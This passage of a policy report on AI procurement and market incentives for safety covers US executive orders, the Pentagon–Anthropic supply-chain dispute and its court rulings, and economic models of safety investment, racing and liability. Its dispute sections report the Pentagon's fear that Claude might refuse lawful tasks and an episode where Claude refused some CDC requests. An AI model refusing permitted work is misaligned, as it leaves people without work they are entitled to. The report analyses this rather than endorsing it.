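| OMB M-25-21 | Binds federal agencies | Yes, for high-impact uses | Faster adoption of AI |
| OMB M-25-22 | Binds federal agencies | Partly, through terms on testing and monitoring | Competition, data rights, American products |
| OMB M-26-04 | Binds agencies that buy language models | Documents only | Political neutrality and factual accuracy |
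| GSA clause | Still a proposal in July 2026 | Mostly about data protection | Government control of its data |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary for developers | Tests of cyber capability, partly classified | National security |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary | Yes, if the buyer uses the full version | Compliance with the AI Act |
| UK guidance | Advice | No standard results | Openness about bidders' use of AI |

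### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

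The order explicitly rules out requiring a licence or government approval before release. Tech Policy Press notes that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines.

The testing could still make models safer. The government may find a dangerous ability in time for the developer to add safeguards, or for selected companies to repair their software. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and its work covers biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

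Private buyers will learn much less. Benchmarks of cyber capability measure how much damage a model could do, not whether the supplier's filters would prevent it. The benchmarks are also classified, so a hospital or a bank can't check them. A supplier's announcement that it took part is only weak evidence, since a careless supplier could also take part and keep the results to itself.

There are good reasons to keep attack methods secret. But the government could publish a short statement for each model, giving the version tested and whether its safeguards held, without describing the attacks.

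### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

A buyer can also use its power to remove restrictions that a supplier considers necessary for safety. The Pentagon had better evidence about Claude than almost any other customer, and its dispute with Anthropic was over who decides how to use the model.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, among other things, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With these limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

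The limits existed only in the contract. According to the district court, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's new AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract with the department include such a term.

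Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use a wartime production law to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

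The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day, the official who had written the memorandum justifying the designation emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

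OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In July it said its contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound very similar to the ones the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic.

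There are at least two explanations. The Pentagon may have made an exception to its own rule, or OpenAI's limits may rule out only what the law and the department's policies already prohibit. In an internal message, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", but he was criticising a rival that had just replaced his company. To compare the two suppliers, a buyer would need to see the contracts, including the terms on who interprets the limits and what happens if the Pentagon breaks them.

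### The government's case and the company's

The government argues that elected leaders and the officers they appoint should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law. A private company that can forbid a lawful use has some control over military operations without answering to voters. The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse an order during a battle. It said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to one of its limits only if officials called the company in real time, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

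The concern about refusals has some basis, because a safeguard suitable for the public can obstruct legitimate government work. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and the court record contains no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

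Anthropic answered that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do. It said it had never tried to block a particular military operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to the operation an Anthropic executive had asked about. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

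Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about reliability, so the contract could have named a test, approved by both sides, that Claude had to pass before the limit on those weapons was lifted. More testing wouldn't have settled the disagreement over surveillance, which was about what a government should be allowed to do.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in a California court and in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. By late March the California court had temporarily blocked Hegseth's ban on contractors and one of the two designations. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court's comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interference in military supply during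 a conflict.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in California. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the law behind this designation covers sabotage by an adversary, and that nobody had shown such sabotage. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

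The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant.

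Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case requires a hostile motive, but the D.C. Circuit majority held that the law in its own case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, does not. Judge Karen Henderson would have required malicious intent under that law too. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

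On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for the department, but the ruling doesn't stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

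### What other buyers can learn from the dispute

Other buyers shouldn't treat the supply-chain-risk label as a warning about Claude itself, because the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, but the concern could be reasonable even if Claude is as safe as its rivals.

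The majority was right that any supplier can train the next version of its model to refuse something the contract permits, and that the buyer may not find out until it needs the model to do it. Testing each version before use will catch frequent refusals but may miss rare ones.

Anthropic's refusal is also fairly good evidence that the company will defend a limit it has stated publicly, because refusing was expensive. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against that estimate. A supplier that didn't care about the two limits would have had little reason to take this risk, though publicity and new customers made up for some of the cost. The refusal is much weaker evidence about how often Claude fails.

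Other suppliers may instead conclude that a restriction isn't worth keeping. Suppose it has a one in ten chance of provoking a government into measures that cost the supplier $2 billion. Keeping the restriction costs $200 million on average. If it would attract careful customers who bring in only $50 million of profit, a supplier interested only in money will drop it. Losing one customer is a normal business risk, but Hegseth's order would also have taken away customers who were content with Anthropic's terms. Limits on that kind of punishment therefore protect other buyers' choice of supplier.

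### Do strict rules leave fewer suppliers?

Much of the cost of complying with procurement rules is fixed. If the required tests and documents cost $1 million a year and a supplier makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it needs $5 million a year in government sales to cover the cost. A leading supplier may hardly notice the expense, but a small one with $2 million a year in government sales would do better to withdraw.

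Withdrawals like this can make a market noticeably more concentrated. Suppose five suppliers have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of government spending, which gives an HHI of 2,850. If the two smallest leave and the other three divide those sales in proportion to their own shares, the HHI rises to about 3,770. Rules on where a model comes from can have a similar effect. Chinese developers receive most of the spending on open-weight models, so a preference for American products removes many of the cheaper alternatives.

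Governments should still ask for evidence, but they can reduce its cost by letting one evaluation serve every agency. A supplier selling to ten agencies would then pay $200,000 for one evaluation instead of $2 million for ten. The government could also pay for small suppliers' evaluations, or require the most expensive evidence only for dangerous uses. Lowering the safety standard for small suppliers would be worse, because their models can do just as much harm in the same job.

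Second-source rules require a buyer to keep at least two suppliers ready to do the same work. The buyer can then compare them on identical tasks and credibly threaten to leave one for the other.

Keeping a second supplier ready costs money, since staff must connect and test both products. Suppose this costs $300,000 a year and cuts the cost of an unexpected move from $6 million to $1 million. The second supplier is then worth keeping if the chance of having to move is above 6 per cent a year.

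The Pentagon's experience suggests that switching suppliers takes months even for a customer with alternatives. On 5 March the department gave itself 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 11 September it still expected to need until October to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The court orders may explain some of the delay.

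A second-source rule should require two suppliers whose models come from different developers, because two resellers of the same model offer no protection against a fault in it. If the rule allows any two qualified companies, a buyer will probably choose two leading suppliers, and smaller ones will gain nothing. Reserving perhaps a fifth of the work for a newer supplier that passes the same safety tests would give it revenue to cover fixed costs.

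A second supplier gives a buyer more bargaining power, whatever the buyer wants. The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's limits partly because, as Hegseth told the company, it had many other suppliers. A public buyer that wants safer AI should therefore write the safety evidence it needs into the requirements for both suppliers, so that neither can win the work by offering less.

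## Would suppliers provide more safety if buyers could see it?

Strong contract terms may let a buyer find out which supplier is safer, but the buyer must also be willing to pay for the safer service, and the supplier must find it worth offering. If every buyer knew exactly how much harm each model did, suppliers could charge for preventing harm to their customers, but they would have no new reason to prevent harm to anyone else. Competition to build the most capable model could also still push them to hurry.

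### What would a fully informed buyer pay for?

Suppose a supplier's service to one buyer causes 100 units of expected harm a year. The buyer bears 10 of them and outsiders bear the other 90. A buyer that knows these figures and considers only its own losses will pay at most 10 extra to have all the harm removed. If removing it costs the supplier 30, the supplier won't do it, although society would gain 70. Better information can't fix this, because the buyer already knows the figures.

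In practice a supplier chooses among separate safety measures, and informed buyers will pay for some of them.

| Measure | Cost | Harm to the buyer prevented | Harm to others prevented | Will an informed buyer pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong answers | 5 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Stronger filters against misuse | 15 | 1 | 50 | No |
| Better protection of the model's parameters | 20 | 1 | 30 | No |

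Each measure prevents more harm than it costs, but the buyer pays only for the first, which prevents 10 of the 100 units of harm. The other two would prevent 82 more at a cost of 35.

Now suppose buyers can see nothing, but the supplier has to compensate other people for all the harm it does them. It will strengthen the filters and protect the parameters, which saves it 80 in compensation. It won't reduce wrong answers, because that costs 5 and saves only 4. In this example, the supplier takes all three measures only if buyers are informed and it is liable to other people.

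Some buyers care about harm to strangers, or at least about the bad press it brings. If a buyer counts each unit of harm to others as *w* units of harm to itself, it will pay 1 + 50*w* for the stronger filters, which covers their cost when *w* is at least 0.28. Covering the cost of protecting the parameters requires a *w* of about 0.63. Some people moved to Claude during the Pentagon dispute, which suggests that *w* is above zero for some consumers, and it should be higher for governments.

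### Why a supplier may invest too little even for its customers

A supplier may also neglect harm that falls on its customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one supplier that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer-service chatbot. If one agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, that agency's reputation suffers, but the supplier loses nothing directly.

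The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm knows how much the supplier spent when they bargain over an access fee. The firms then decide how much further safety training to do with their own data, and finally how much to sell.

Tsoy uses a standard bargaining model in which each firm and the supplier split the gain from their own deal and take everyone else's deals as given. Let *S* be what a firm gains from using the model before it pays anything above running costs. Let φ be the supplier's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. With a flat subscription,

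fee above running costs = φ × *S*.

Safety training raises *S* for every firm, but the supplier pays the full cost and gets back only a share φ of the gain. Suppose a safety project costs $3 million and would save each of ten firms $500,000, or $5 million in total. If φ is 0.5, the supplier can raise its fees by only $2.5 million, so it drops the project. The firms could cover the shortfall by contributing another $50,000 each in advance, and each would still come out $200,000 ahead, but each would be tempted to let the others pay.

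The shortfall can be large. Let ρ, also between 0 and 1, measure how well the supplier's safety data carries over to its customers' tasks. If the firms also do some of their own training, the supplier's safety level under flat fees is φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) times the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. When φ and ρ are both 0.5, the supplier provides a quarter of that profit-maximising level.

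The final product isn't necessarily less safe, however. If the firms would do some of their own training either way, they make up the whole difference, and the industry reaches the same level of safety but spends more. End customers get a less safe product when the firms don't make up the difference.

Charging by the token weakens the supplier's incentive further. A higher token price raises each firm's cost per sale and sends business to its rivals, so the supplier captures less of the gain. With ten firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and ρ still at 0.5, the supplier's safety level is about a third lower than with a flat fee. The think tank CNAS (2026) says that how AI companies make money may raise or lower end users' demand for safety.

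Competition between the customers has the opposite effect. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from other agencies, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. If accident costs fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety data, the same ten firms each aim for twice the amount that would be best for the group.

In an appendix, Tsoy sketches what happens with several suppliers. A firm that can turn to a rival supplier negotiates a lower fee, but the reduction doesn't depend on how much its current supplier has spent on safety. The supplier's incentive to invest in safety therefore stays the same, and Tsoy suggests that the number of suppliers shouldn't change his results much. The argument requires some switching cost, because price competition would otherwise leave suppliers with no profit.

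It also seems to assume that each supplier serves as many firms as before. In Tsoy's formula, when ρ is 0.5, a supplier with five customers would choose a quarter of the safety level it would choose with ten, because fewer firms share the benefit. So the number of suppliers may matter more than the appendix suggests, at least for who does the safety training.

The model covers ordinary errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, which more training data steadily reduces. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Harm to outsiders affects safety spending only when it leads to fines or lost reputation for the firms.

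### Do more developers make the race riskier?

Catastrophic risk depends more on how developers compete with each other than on what they sell. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but lowers the firm's chance of building AGI first.

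When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, they collectively put more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

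Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it first, and that there is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 200. The expected value of building it first is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so each firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going ahead anyway, staying out is worth −80, while joining with an even chance of being first is worth 0.6 × 50 − 80, or −50. The firm therefore joins, and would do so even if its entry raised the risk of catastrophe from 40 to just under 52 per cent.

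Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. The extra resources raise the risk of catastrophe when there are more firms than the critical number, but they can lower it when there are fewer, because developers can then put more into safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated market.

Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models developers who choose how tightly to restrict what their technology may do. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but if any developer goes past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A single developer is safest, and two rivals are the least safe. With *N* developers, the temptation to loosen restrictions is proportional to roughly (*N*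 − 1)/*N*² when the prize for winning is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. That is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten. The temptation falls because a little extra power is less likely to change who wins when there are many developers.

The two results differ because the models make different assumptions. In the 2025 model, a developer that chooses caution gives up power but not money or computing capacity, and there is no fixed pool of resources to divide. The newer model probably fits frontier AI better, since safety researchers and capability researchers compete for the same chips. But new developers have brought new money into the industry, so the newer model's assumption of a fixed pool is questionable.

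*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers some support for the newer result. In its model, each lab races harder as labs are added if the industry's total hazard at a given research effort doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

The models also differ on whether one careful company can slow the others. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that competitors slow down only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Gan's finding gives some support to Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

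### When competitors release too early, or wait for each other

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition between two firms can lead them to release a technology too early or too late. In their model, each firm has an AI technology that may be unsafe. It can release the technology in the first period, after which everyone learns whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to release it. Private tests may miss a danger. A firm that releases an unsafe technology pays for part of the harm and can withdraw the product.

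Two further assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that a firm that releases early keeps more than half the market if its rival releases later. The second is that the two firms' technologies tend to be safe or unsafe together, because modern AI systems are built in very similar ways.

The table applies their formulas to two hypothetical markets. One unit is what a safe product would earn in one period if it had the whole market, and an unsafe product would cost its firm the same amount.

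| Expected profit of each firm | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.302 | 0.069 |
| Both release early | 0.282 | 0.100 |
| It releases early and its rival waits | 0.404 | 0.040 |
| It waits and its rival releases early | 0.160 | 0.160 |

(In market A, a technology has a 52 per cent chance of being unsafe, tests catch every danger, an early firm keeps 90 per cent of the market, and the correlation between the two technologies is 0.5. In market B, the chance is 60 per cent, tests catch three-quarters of dangers, an early firm keeps 60 per cent, and the technologies are always both safe or both unsafe.)

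In market A, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn 0.282 each, though each would earn 0.302 if both waited for the test results. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If the chance that the technology is unsafe rose to 60 per cent, each firm would release early only if it expected the other to do so.

In market B, each firm prefers to wait and learn from its rival's release, so neither goes first, although both would earn more if they released together. The public may well benefit from this delay, because firms pay for only part of the harm. When the harm to society is very large, Choi and colleagues find that it is usually best if both firms wait.

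A race to the bottom is more likely when the first mover has a bigger advantage and when the technologies are more similar. Greater similarity makes it more likely that two safe products will compete in the second period, which makes an early lead more valuable.

Both this result and the one about the AGI race arise because firms hurry to win a prize or a lasting share of the market, which they would do even if buyers had perfect safety ratings. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' final payoff to isolate their incentive to develop faster.

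Informed buyers could make the timing of releases worse in one respect. Choi and colleagues note that part of the first mover's larger share may be a premium for a technology that has proved safe. A firm can earn that premium only by releasing its product, so buyers who insist on a good record in use give it another reason to release early. Buyers who reward good results on pre-release tests would avoid this problem if the tests are reliable.

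### Would a more concentrated market take more account of harm?

*Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings working paper, argues that concentration may let producers take better account of accidents and misuse, because competition can make them release products sooner and spend less on safety research. But it also argues that concentration weakens market forces, so the most advanced developers may need regulation similar to that of public utilities, with standards for safety, privacy and reliability.

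The case for having fewer suppliers is weak if it depends on a larger supplier bearing more of the losses from a catastrophe. Suppose three suppliers would each lose 100 in a catastrophe that costs everyone else 10,000, so that each bears about 1 per cent of the total loss. If they merged, the single supplier would bear 300, or 2.9 per cent, and would still have no financial reason to consider the other 97 per cent.

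The prospect of ending the race is a better argument. Gan's model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months. A common rule on how much computing power they put into research would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

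Gan then removes the causes of the race one at a time. Removing the contest for commercial leadership first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk, or 69 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent. When he averages over the order in which he removes the causes, the contest's share falls to 65 and 44 per cent respectively, which is still substantial.

Merging the suppliers would end that contest but leave buyers with no other supplier to choose. A common rule on research would keep the companies separate and competing for customers, though it would have to cover every serious developer, including those in other countries.

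The two views are mostly about different harms. Competition gives a supplier a reason to fix errors that customers notice and can avoid by switching. It also gives the supplier a reason to rush a dangerous system, which customers can do little to prevent. A market could therefore have the right number of suppliers to encourage accurate answers but too many to encourage careful development.

### Which harms need more than information?

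The table gives a rough division of the work. The entries are judgements based on these models and on the evidence about buyers, and the boundaries between them aren't sharp.

| Harm | What informed buyers can do | What liability can do | What regulation can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common errors that hurt the buyer | A lot, if they can switch | Add a little | Help buyers who can't judge quality |
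| Rare failures that hurt the buyer | Something, with evidence from outside their own use | Help, if contracts cover real losses | Set minimum standards for high-stakes uses |
| Harm to identifiable outsiders, such as rejected job applicants | Little, unless they fear lawsuits or bad press | A lot, if victims can prove the cause | Require testing and records that victims can use |
| Misuse and stolen parameters | Very little | Something, but the cause is often hard to trace | Require safeguards and security |
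| Catastrophe from a hurried race | Almost nothing | Something, up to what a supplier can pay | Limit speed or release for every developer |

Liability increases safety training only if it makes somebody pay for harm that nobody pays for now. An appendix to Tsoy's paper considers a law that moves part of the customers' existing liability to the supplier. The supplier raises its fees to match, and the amount of safety training doesn't change. New liability can increase that training, but it also makes the model less profitable, which tends to reduce it. The net effect is an increase when training can prevent most of the accidents.

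Making a supplier pay for all the harm it causes can also be too strict. For a monopolist, Choi and colleagues find that the best liability is

*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*),

where *D* is the total harm and *C* is the benefit to consumers for each unit of the supplier's profit. If consumers gain three times as much as the supplier, the supplier gets a quarter of the total benefit and should bear a quarter of the harm. A supplier that bore all of it would hold back some products that society would be better off having. With two competing firms this rule isn't enough, because the advantage of moving first can still lead them to release too early. Choi and colleagues see this as a reason for direct regulation based on risk, like the EU's AI Act.

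For the largest harms, liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A supplier worth $500 billion would bear at most a tenth of a $5 trillion disaster. Partial liability may still help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two firms that choose how fast to develop, shows that a slower pace is easier to sustain if the firms bear any of society's losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe release even when the risk is existential. Under such a scheme, suppliers would have to pay before a disaster, perhaps through compulsory insurance or a deposit, because nobody could collect damages after the worst outcomes.

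Regulation can address harms that neither buyers nor courts will make suppliers pay for, but the rule has to match the harm. In the opening example, informed buyers refused to pay for filters or security, and a minimum standard could require either one. Tsoy warns that a very strict standard could drive a supplier out of the market.

Safety standards also don't stop a race. The White House accord, for example, sets no limit on how fast its signatories develop AI. Gan expects its audits to reduce some risk without slowing anyone down, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. In his scenario, making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, while a common rule on research lowers it to 4 per cent.
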